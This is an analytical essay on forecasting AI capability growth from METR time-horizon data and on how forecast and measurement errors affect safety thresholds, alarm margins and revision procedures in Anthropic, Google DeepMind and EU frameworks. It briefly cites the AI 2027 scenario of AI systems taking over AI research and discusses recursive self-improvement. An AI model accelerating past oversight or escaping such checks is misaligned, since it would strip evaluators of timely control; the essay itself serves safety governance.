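The same arithmetic may help explain why time horizons have grown more steadily than scores on many individual benchmarks. A model that is 90% accurate per step has an even chance of finishing a task of about 7 steps, and one that is 99% accurate has an even chance at about 69. Cutting the error rate tenfold makes the feasible task about ten times longer whatever the starting rate, so progress does not suddenly become visible at a particular level of accuracy.

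### Predicting skills and rare behaviour

When OpenAI trained GPT-4, it tried to predict the model's programming ability in addition to its loss. It measured how the average logarithm of the success rate on a set of programming problems improved in smaller models, then extended that curve over a thousandfold increase in compute. The prediction was good for most of the problems. But OpenAI's report on the model also describes a task, judging whether a bet was sensible as opposed to lucky, on which earlier models had done worse as they grew and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

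Another method forecasts capabilities from models that already exist. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that a few underlying factors explained most of the differences in benchmark scores among about 100 public models. Within each model family, these factors rise smoothly with compute. When plotted against them, skills that had looked emergent followed S-shaped curves whose upper part could be predicted from weaker models. This method is much cheaper than training a series of models for the purpose, but it works best for skills related to those in the benchmarks.

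Charlie Snell and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on examples of a task begin to succeed at it at a smaller scale than models that aren't, and that more examples lower that scale further. They could sometimes use this shift to predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much compute would succeed at the task without fine-tuning. Training compute has historically grown about fivefold a year, so a factor of four gives less than a year's warning.

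Forecasting rare behaviour is a different problem, because the model already exists. A developer may test 1,000 prompts before release, and users may then send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic estimated the probability that each test prompt would produce a harmful answer, even when that probability was far too small for one to appear during the test. The highest probability in a sample rises predictably as the sample grows, so they could extrapolate to larger numbers of prompts. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many prompts. The method assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones, which is reasonable for ordinary users but much less so for an attacker looking for a weakness.

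Regulators cannot yet use any of these methods to reliably predict when models will gain a dangerous skill that is several years away. Most long-range forecasts instead extend the trend in an overall measure of ability, most often METR's time horizon.

### Doubling times and yearly growth

A doubling time converts into yearly growth by a simple formula:

growth per year = 2^(365 / doubling time in days)

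Small differences in doubling time therefore produce large differences in the forecast. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) gave separate doubling times for 2024 and the first part of 2025. The table compares them with METR's estimates. The last column projects the 12 hours METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 forward one year at each rate.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | 12-hour horizon after a year |
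|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times | 41 hours |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times | 47 hours |
| Greenblatt, 2025 to August | 135 days | 6.5 times | 78 hours |
| METR, since 2024, as of January 2026 | 89 days | 17 times | 206 hours |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.6 months (110 days) | 10 times | 121 hours |

Forecasts based on the slowest and fastest rates differ by a factor of five after one year and about 26 after two. Estimates of past progress also differ. In August 2025 Greenblatt judged that progress that year had been about 50% faster than before, with no very large jumps. Five months later, using some longer tasks and newer models, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for 2024 and 2025 together, far shorter than either of his figures. Someone who forecast 2026 from the data available in August 2025 would therefore have started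 from a different estimate of past progress as well as a different trend.

The table does not show a steady acceleration. The November rate is slower than the January one, though the tasks had changed and the difference may be noise. METR also warned in January that it could not compare growth in the old and new suites over the whole period, because it had not retested the models from before 2023.

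Comparing individual models gives similar results. Based on the horizons Lee lists, the doubling time was about 6 months between GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1, just under 4 months between o1 and GPT-5, and 3 months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The last figure is very uncertain because METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. A horizon of 5 hours would mean a doubling time of about 8 months, and 66 hours would mean about 6 weeks.

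Between GPT-4 and o1, time horizons rose from 4 minutes to 40, mostly through the range in which Nguyen and Fithian find that longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for AI. If they are right, the underlying ability grew more slowly in those years than the horizons suggest, and the later acceleration was larger.

The UK's AI Security Institute also underestimated progress on cyber tasks. It first estimated that the length of task models could complete doubled every eight months, a 2.8-fold increase each year. It later revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, a 5.9-fold increase each year, which doubled the forecast for one year ahead. Newer models then exceeded both trends.

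### Which curve to extend

A forecaster must also choose between a straight line and a curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight shapes, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each shape to the data up to some point, measured how well the fit predicted the models released over the next six months, then added an observation and repeated the test. This is better than choosing the curve that best fits all the data, because a flexible curve can fit the past well and still predict badly.

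Epoch AI applied the test to four measures: its own Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combination of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, which tests whether models can write programs for unusual machine-learning problems. The first three had accelerated since 2023. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, predicted those three best. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

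On WeirdML, a single straight line worked best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in recent training. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it says its analysis might have missed a change in the trend. It also notes that the other three measures concentrate on easily checked work in programming and mathematics, so forecasts for biology or persuasion should use their growth rate cautiously.

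The data are best described by two trend lines, with a break in late 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Forecasters who extrapolated from earlier data could not have drawn the second line, because there were no data points for it yet.

Forecasters have also predicted slowdowns that have not appeared so far. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after METR's January update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 and return to the old seven-month doubling time. It argued that companies had been expanding reinforcement learning from a small base and could not keep multiplying it so quickly once it took up a large share of their compute. One reader thought the slowdown had already begun at the 80% success level, where recent models lay on the older, slower trend. But Claude Mythos Preview then reached an 80% horizon of about four hours, according to Naam, and METR's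 November growth rate is close to the faster trend. The limit on reinforcement learning may still slow growth in 2027.

### Forecasters who expected too little

Professional forecasters and AI researchers have often underestimated progress on benchmarks. In August 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores for June 2022. The best model at the time scored about 7% on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The forecasters expected 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%. On a broad test of academic knowledge, they expected 57.1%, and the best model scored 67.5%. They overestimated progress on one measure, how well image-recognition systems resist deliberately altered pictures.

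In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament that included AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on other questions). By 2025, the outcomes of four questions about AI benchmarks were known. On average, the experts had given the actual outcomes a probability of about 25% and the superforecasters about 10%. In July 2025, two companies announced that their AI had achieved a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Skill at forecasting elections or wars evidently did not transfer well to a field growing this fast. However, four questions are a small sample, and their outcomes are related because a general improvement in models affects them all.

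The institute's 2025 study of biological risk asked 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters when an AI model would match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median specialist expected this after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it in April 2025. The specialists had also estimated that such a model would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%.

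The specialists' second estimate may be wrong too, because they may have overestimated how much the test score would matter in practice. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with access to o3 showed no clear benefit on the main outcome.

Forecasts by individuals in 2026 went wrong in the same direction. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a January forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at the time, about five hours. At the old seven-month doubling time, this would have grown to about 18 hours by December, and the forecast allowed for possible acceleration. A month later, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. At the November doubling time, five hours would become about 60 by the end of the year, well above the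 80th percentile. The post cautions against taking the 12-hour estimate literally.

Progress was also uneven. *Hurtling through 2026* compares a set of personal predictions with events up to the summer and finds mathematics well ahead of schedule, and logistics and video roughly on schedule. One prediction was that AI would write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. By then, AI agents had solved more than a dozen open problems with formally checked proofs, but several mathematically minded readers doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough for a paper. The post therefore calls the prediction ambiguous but "beaten in spirit". The same wording in a legal threshold would have led to the same dispute, with more serious consequences.

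### Forecasters who expected too much

Forecasters also often expected progress too early in 2025. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by that August. GPT-5, the strongest model at the time, reached about three hours. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved from about 2031 to about 2033 during the year. This means forecasters thought their earlier dates were too early, although the question is unresolved and those dates can't yet be counted as wrong.

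The best-known example is AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and become far more capable than people within months. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved to 2028. The group kept 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year, so it would be unfair to score the scenario as a median forecast. The Independent reported that by the end of December, Kokotajlo thought events were "somewhat slower" than in the scenario and gave his own forecast as around 2030.

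AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's earlier statements, and later updates continue the record.

| Date of statement | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | 2027 |
| February 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | 2028 |
| August 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | End of 2029 |
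| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because they use different milestones. Under the definition in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an automated coder exists once a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone because it can take over AI research as a whole. The last change is therefore larger than it looks, since Kokotajlo now expects the harder milestone before the date he gave in April for the easier one.

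His forecast moved about three years later in 2025, then moved earlier again in 2026. Forecasters should respond to evidence, but a date that moves by three years within a year cannot support a precise deadline for new safeguards. The group's forecasts also depend partly on METR's work. According to AI Futures Project, its original forecasting model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need, so an error in those time horizons would also affect the group's dates.

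### The revisions of November 2026

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that the latest forecast changes came after METR published an estimate on 5 November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. All the group's forecasters now thought 2027 was the likely year unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all office work would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo had earlier put the chance of an acceleration like the one they saw at about 4%.

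Greenblatt's expectations for 2026 were also too low, after being too high for 2025. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The article argues that people should have changed their minds before METR's report, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing a similar pace for months. That criticism of the forecasters is fair if the companies' statements were credible, but companies that sell AI have reasons to overstate their progress, so an outside check deserves more weight.

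Naam replied, also in November, that the forecasters are extrapolating from the wrong numbers, because agents do much worse on real work at OpenAI and Google than benchmark horizons suggest. Naam adds that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimates the length of real tasks that AI can complete by a factor of more than 100. For software, the scenario projected that AI would complete tasks several months long by late 2026 and more than a year long by the end of 2027.

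A hundredfold error is about 6.6 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, real work would reach the scenario's level about two years late. That delay would matter much more to a government preparing for 2027 than to one setting rules for the 2030s. Naam also makes the stronger claim that the gap keeps growing, in which case adding a fixed delay would not correct the forecast. His evidence for this is four months of slow growth in OpenAI's 80% horizon, which can cast doubt on the fast forecasts but can't support a rival forecast.

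The cause of the recent acceleration is also in dispute. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, though they don't establish how much came from AI itself. METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI's help with research, but Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that estimate from the public version. If spending is the main cause, progress should slow when investors stop increasing their budgets. But if it is AI's contribution, each stronger model could speed up development of the next, and even a forecast based on the 3.6-month doubling time would be too slow.

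## What forecast error does to a threshold fixed in advance

A threshold can fail even if everyone applies it honestly, because the forecast behind it may put a dangerous ability in the wrong year, the test may misjudge a model, or the danger may begin at a different level from the one chosen. A simple mathematical model converts such errors into months and shows how far below the dangerous level an alarm must be set to allow for them.

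### A model of the crossing date

If ability doubles at a constant rate, the time until it reaches a threshold is

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold / present level)

Suppose a government wants stronger safeguards once a model has a 50% time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours in February 2026. Reaching 167 hours would take 3.8 more doublings. The table shows how long that would take from February 2026 at three of the doubling times in the previous section. The last two columns assume that the true horizon was longer or shorter than 12 hours by a factor of 2.3, the shift that ErnestScribbler found for a systematic error in human task times.

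| Doubling time | Wait if 12 hours was right | Wait if the true horizon was 28 hours | Wait if it was 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months | 8 months | 15 months |
| 110 days | 14 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| 207 days | 26 months | 18 months | 34 months |

The crossing could therefore fall anywhere between September 2026 and December 2028.

If the doubling time is wrong, the error in the forecast date grows with each doubling left before the threshold, so it matters most for distant thresholds. A measurement error shifts the date by the same number of doublings however far away the threshold is, about 1.2 for an error of a factor of 2.3. Suppose a forecaster assumes a doubling time of 89 days when the true figure is 110. The forecast is then off by 21 days per doubling, while the measurement error shifts it by 132 days. The wrong doubling time therefore has the larger effect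 only if the threshold is more than six doublings away.

Kwa and colleagues argued in 2025 that even a tenfold error in METR's absolute measurements would change arrival dates by only around two years. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which took almost two years at the old doubling time of seven months and would take one year at 3.6 months. An error of that size may not matter much to someone deciding whether to prepare in this decade or the next, but a company about to release a model would still be misjudging its ability by a factor of ten, however few months of progress that represents.

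The doubling time also depends on which tasks evaluators choose. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) finds a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days on the old task suite and 131 days on the new one. In the illustration, switching to the new suite would bring the crossing forward from 21 months to 16. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and the two estimates also use somewhat different sets of models.

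A constant doubling time is also an assumption. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR doesn't use release dates to estimate horizons, so its method doesn't build in the steady growth it observed. But *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* shows that curves with very different futures fit the past equally well. Assuming a constant doubling time is therefore reasonable for a nearby threshold but a poor guide to a distant one. If the first doubling took 110 days and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the wait for the month-long threshold would fall from 14 months to 12. If each took 10% longer, it would rise to 16. For a threshold ten doublings away, about six years of human work, the wait would be 3.0 years with a constant doubling time, 2.0 years if doublings sped up at that rate, and 4.8 years if they slowed down.

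### Wrong date, wrong measurement, wrong level

If only the forecast date is wrong, tests will still detect when the model reaches the threshold, but the safeguards may not be ready. The January forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* was a 24-hour time horizon at the end of 2026. METR estimated 12 hours in February, and one doubling at the November rate would bring that to 24 hours by late May. If METR's noisy estimate was right, a company that had scheduled better security for December would have been seven months late. Similarly, OpenAI worked out much of its response to Critical cyber capabilities only after GPT-6 Astra had them.

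A measurement error means a threshold is triggered at the wrong level of ability. METR's estimate for GPT-5 was 138 minutes on the old suite and 214 on the new one, so the model would have crossed a three-hour threshold only on the new suite. The software that runs the tests can also affect the estimate. On the old tasks, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 122 minutes using one evaluation program and 164 using another. These differences are within METR's confidence intervals, but even a small difference can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. The intervals are much wider for the strongest models. According to Lee, METR's David Rein stressed how noisy the Claude Opus 4.6 result was.

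The level can be wrong even when the date and the measurement are right. A threshold set at the virology test score of OpenAI's o3, for example, would probably have been too low for the danger from untrained novices, who gained no clear benefit from the model in the laboratory. The level can also be too high, since a 50% horizon may cross it long after the model becomes useful to attackers who can check each exploit. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. If that ratio holds, a rule that uses 80% instead of 50% delays the crossing by 2.3 doublings, or about eight months at the November rate.

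Preparing earlier protects against a wrong forecast of when a model will reach the threshold, while a safety margin allows for errors in measuring the model's capabilities. A margin also gives some protection if the threshold is set too high, but if the threshold is too low, a margin only adds false alarms. Correcting the threshold requires new evidence about how people come to harm, which better capability tests cannot provide.

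### How wide a safety margin must be

Suppose evaluators test every six months and set the alarm exactly at the dangerous level. In the worst case, developers reach that level the day after a test. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, ability grows 2^(6/3.6), or 3.2 times, before the next one. If the test also underestimates ability by a factor of 2.3, evaluators could miss the crossing for ten months and discover a model at 7.3 times the dangerous level. To prevent this, they have to lower the alarm by the same factor:

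alarm level = dangerous level / (measurement error × 2^(test interval / doubling time))

With these numbers, the alarm must be set at about one seventh of the dangerous level, or 23 hours if the danger begins at 167 hours. METR's old suite had too few long tasks to support such an alarm. Its interval for Claude Mythos Preview extended well above and below 23 hours, so nobody could have told whether the model had reached that level.

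More frequent tests allow a smaller margin:

| Time between tests | Growth between tests | Margin with measurement error | Alarm for a 167-hour danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10 times | 23 times | 7 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 7.3 times | 23 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 4.1 times | 41 hours |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 2.8 times | 60 hours |
| Continuous | None | 2.3 times | 73 hours |

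Most of the gain from testing more often comes from shortening the interval between tests to a few months. Evaluators who already test every month can gain more by making their measurements more accurate than by testing even more often, because repeating a test doesn't remove systematic error.

The margin of seven leaves out the time a company needs to install safeguards. If that takes three months, the interval in the formula must be nine months instead of six. This lowers the alarm to one thirteenth of the dangerous level, or about 13 hours, just above METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

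It also treats 2.3 as the largest possible error. If 2.3 is instead one standard deviation, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true horizon will be more than 2.3 times the measured one about 16% of the time. Allowing for two standard deviations raises the measurement factor to 5.3 and the total margin to about 17, which would put the alarm at 10 hours.

The formula for the margin itself depends on the growth forecast whose errors the margin is meant to cover. A regulator who assumed the old 207-day doubling time would have thought a margin of about four was enough for tests six months apart. At the rate Kinniment and colleagues measured, a model could then reach 1.7 times the dangerous level before evaluators noticed. If progress became twice as fast again, the growth between tests would be squared, rising from 3.2 times to 10 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards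 Potential RSI in 2027* reports a speedup of about this size, citing METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times.

Progress also comes in jumps when companies finish new models. Lee notes that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. A smooth curve with a 3.6-month doubling time would have risen by less than 50% in that time. Testing each new model before anyone relies on it is therefore safer than testing by the calendar alone.

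### What false alarms cost

With a wide margin, alarms usually go off early. If tests are accurate and growth is steady, an alarm set at one seventh of the dangerous level goes off about ten months before the model reaches that level. If the test overestimates the model by a factor of 2.3, the alarm goes off almost 15 months before. In the worst case the margin was designed for, the alarm leaves no time to spare.

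During those months the developer pays for protection it does not yet need. OpenAI's extra monitoring for Astra added about 20% to computing costs. Restrictions on a company's own use of its models can cost more. OpenAI reports that in October 2026 its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. A false alarm that took those agents away for months would slow all of OpenAI's work, including safety research, because its safety researchers would lose them too.

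How many false alarms to tolerate depends on what a missed crossing costs. A developer should respond once the probability of danger exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed crossing)

Suppose, again as an illustration, that extra safeguards cost $20 million a month and that a missed crossing causes $20 billion of damage which the safeguards would have prevented. An alarm ten months early then costs $200 million, and the developer should act at a probability of about 1%, which means accepting 99 false alarms for every real one. If the damage were $2 billion, the figure would be about 9%. On this calculation, early alarms are worth their cost for harms on the scale that the companies' frameworks describe, even when the estimates are rough. But the developer pays for false alarms, while the public bears most of the cost of a missed crossing, so a company that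 counts only its own losses will choose too narrow a margin.

In the same illustration, testing every month instead of every six months cuts the margin from 7.3 to 2.8 and avoids five months of early safeguards, which saves $100 million. This takes about 12 extra rounds of tests over the 14 months before the crossing, so the extra rounds are worth running if each costs less than about $8 million. A set of automated tasks should cost far less than that. An eight-week laboratory trial with novices takes too long to run every month.

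If Naam is right that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work, alarms would come even earlier. His 33-fold gap for OpenAI corresponds to 18 months of progress at the November rate. Adjusting for the staff's familiarity with their own code leaves a gap of two to seven times, or 4 to 10 months. If the danger depended on ordinary office research, an alarm based on benchmark hours would be early by that much on top of its margin. But an attacker can choose the jobs that models do best, so the average over all work is a poor reason to drop the margin.

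Repeated false alarms also reduce support for the threshold. Staff who have been through several unnecessary delays will find plausible reasons to raise the limit, and some may be right. Anthropic's abandoned sixfold margin was about the size that the calculation gives, though the company did not measure it in hours. Anthropic dropped the margin because its methods could not establish one, and the formula does not solve that practical problem.

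### Test intervals and margins in actual rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 divided testing into a preliminary assessment and a comprehensive one. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company would "routinely" check whether six months had passed, or effective compute had risen more than fourfold, since the last comprehensive assessment, and would carry out a new one if either had happened. The post objected that "routinely" set no deadline and argued that Anthropic should have promised a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

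The two triggers were well matched. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and quadruples in about six months. The compute trigger adds protection when a company scales up faster than usual, and the calendar trigger covers gains that nobody has counted as compute. But effective compute is an estimate. If algorithms improve twofold a year, it quadruples in seven months, and if they improve sixfold, in five.

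In the discussion of that post, an Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy conceded significant under-elicitation in the company's tests, but said the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have taken them across. This argument uses the distance to the threshold as the safety margin. It is sound for a weak model but stops holding as models improve, since at a doubling time of 3.6 months, a tenfold gap closes in a year.

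The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, called for "early warning" evaluations that would alert the company before a model reached a Critical Capability Level, with enough of a buffer to cover the gap between rounds of tests. The company aimed to run a round after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. At 15-fold growth a year, effective compute takes about eight months to rise sixfold, so the three-month rule would usually have come first. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for its first cyber level without reaching the level itself. It responded by speeding up work on safeguards, which is the purpose of an early warning. Outsiders still could not tell how far the alert threshold was from the capability level.

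The EU's Code of Practice covers both dates and margins. Companies must estimate when they expect to have a model above the highest risk tier they have already reached, and they may give a range or a probability distribution. METR's (2025) template for a company framework therefore includes a section on "estimated timelines to higher tiers". An earlier METR template describes the safety margins as a way "to account for uncertainty". Under the Code, that uncertainty includes capability gains after the assessment and abilities that the tests failed to bring out, which are the two quantities the formula multiplies.

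The Code does not specify the size of the margin, so a company could comply with a factor of two even though this calculation gives seven or more. Its requirement that companies give dates may be more useful. In February 2026, a company could honestly have estimated 8 to 34 months until the month-long threshold. That range is too wide for scheduling safeguards, but the regulator would have known to be ready within 8 months and could later have compared each company's estimates with what happened.

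### Fixed numbers and adjustable ones

Any number in such a rule may be wrong, but the defence of fixed thresholds is that the people best placed to correct a number often gain from changing it. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomes the Code's risk tiers because companies must decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, rather than use their discretion around the time of release. A fixed number also lets outsiders check compliance without trusting anyone's judgement, and helps developers plan.

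The record supports this worry. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders days before a security deadline and withdrew its promise to pause, and OpenAI removed persuasion. All three changes made the rules easier to satisfy, even where the reasons were good. Anthropic also made one rule stricter by requiring safeguards until it could rule a danger out. Still, without other information, the best guess is that a company revising a threshold close to its next model will loosen it.

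Company thresholds are not very fixed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all dated between April and September 2025. Four of the five have version numbers above 1.0. If companies rewrite a threshold about as often as evaluators test against it, fixing it in advance does little to stop companies from changing their minds.

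The case for adjustable thresholds is strongest when keeping a fixed number would defeat the policy behind it. Compute limits are the clearest example because they become outdated both as training runs grow and as algorithms improve. *AI Act Documents* includes a statement by drafters of the Code's safety chapter, who wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties. They warned that the limit of 10^25 FLOP might soon stop matching that aim.

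Some standards become stricter as evaluation methods improve, without anyone rewriting them. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) often requires companies to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out a risk. The drawback is that companies and regulators can disagree about what the state of the art is, whereas they can't disagree about whether one number is higher than another.

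A possible compromise is to fix the revision procedure and let the number change. The rule would state the dangerous level and the reasons for choosing it, give the formula for the alarm, name an outside body to supply the formula's measurements, and set dates for reviews. Any looser number would apply only to models whose training began after the change, so nobody could relax the rule for a model that was about to break it.

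When METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from 207 days to 110, this proposal's formula would have lowered the alarm for month-long tasks from 39 hours to 23 without any debate. An alarm fixed at 39 hours would have become unsafe. The proposal would still have allowed Anthropic to exclude sophisticated insiders in May 2025, but only for later models.

The formula would also have reacted to noise. METR's January figure of 89 days implies an alarm at about 18 hours, and the November figure implies 23. The alarm would have loosened during 2026 although month-long tasks were no less dangerous. Corrections raise the same problem. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports a reduction of up to 20%, which could have taken a model from 25 hours to 20 and back below the alarm. One remedy is to let the alarm tighten automatically but loosen only after a review.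 This would lead to more false alarms over time, because chance errors that tightened the alarm would remain until someone removed them.

A procedure also needs a deadline and a default outcome. The EU has no deadline for revising its compute limit, and California's Legislature can ignore the yearly review of the state's limit. If a review produces no decision, the formula's result should take effect. The procedure should also specify what happens when the measure breaks down, as METR's did between May and November 2026. Treating a model as over the threshold until a valid test shows otherwise would be burdensome, but it would give developers a reason to fund better tests.

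This arrangement deals fairly well with wrong dates and wrong measurements, because an outside body can recalculate both. It helps much less with a wrongly chosen level, because reviewers would still have to judge how much a model helps a criminal. A company that writes its own procedure can also rewrite it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it replaced its whole policy. Under its current *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic aims to have independent outsiders review its risk reports, but they only advise and cannot stop it from changing its rules. A revision procedure can bind a company under pressure only if somebody outside the company controls it.

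## Anthropic's threshold for doubled AI progress

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI speeding up AI research. In its previous public report, which covered the period to 15 July, it had judged itself below the threshold. Between the two statements, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The case is therefore unusually well documented, although most of the best evidence remains secret.

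### What the rule requires

The threshold is meant to warn that AI progress is becoming dangerously fast. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, dangerous abilities of every kind could arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets out two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second is that "we observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". Anthropic does not think its newest released model is close to replacing its staff, so the dispute has been about the doubled rate, which is subject to several conditions.

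| Condition | What the company must estimate |
|---|---|
| Progress is at least twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI | The present rate, and the rate the company would have reached without AI |
| It is also at least twice the fastest rate sustained over three or more model generations without such help | Past rates, and when AI's help became significant |
| Automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling | The shares due to AI, extra staff, extra compute and general productivity |
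| If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely | Future obstacles to progress |

Doubling the rate means making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. In Anthropic's example, training compute grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold.

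If compute still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold to reach that figure. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, they would have to progress three times as fast as before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what such a change demands of researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment. She assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally:

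speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

With the same compute for experiments, tripling the speed of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour. If AI doubled researchers' productivity, algorithms would progress about 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress in Anthropic's example would be only about 20% faster.

This difference is important because much of the public evidence concerns researchers' output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this figure that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, but this is a personal view that some colleagues dispute. If output had only slightly more than doubled, Anthropic would be well short of the threshold.

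### The August report and its private version

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

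In its next Risk Report, published on 14 August, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Zinner adds that Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors had caused the 2025 speedup, though it called its models a key factor in why the faster trends had continued.

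In a private version that METR could read, Anthropic placed itself closer to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures for one leading indicator.

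METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold", though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. METR agreed that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Models could cross the threshold while the risk was still low because it is meant to prompt preparations before the danger arrives.

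METR criticised the public report for understating the acceleration and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair because, although Anthropic's wording matched its central estimate, readers could not tell whether the figure was 1.2 or 1.97. A company at 1.2 might have years to prepare, while one at 1.97 should already have its safeguards in place.

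### Eleven weeks inside the company

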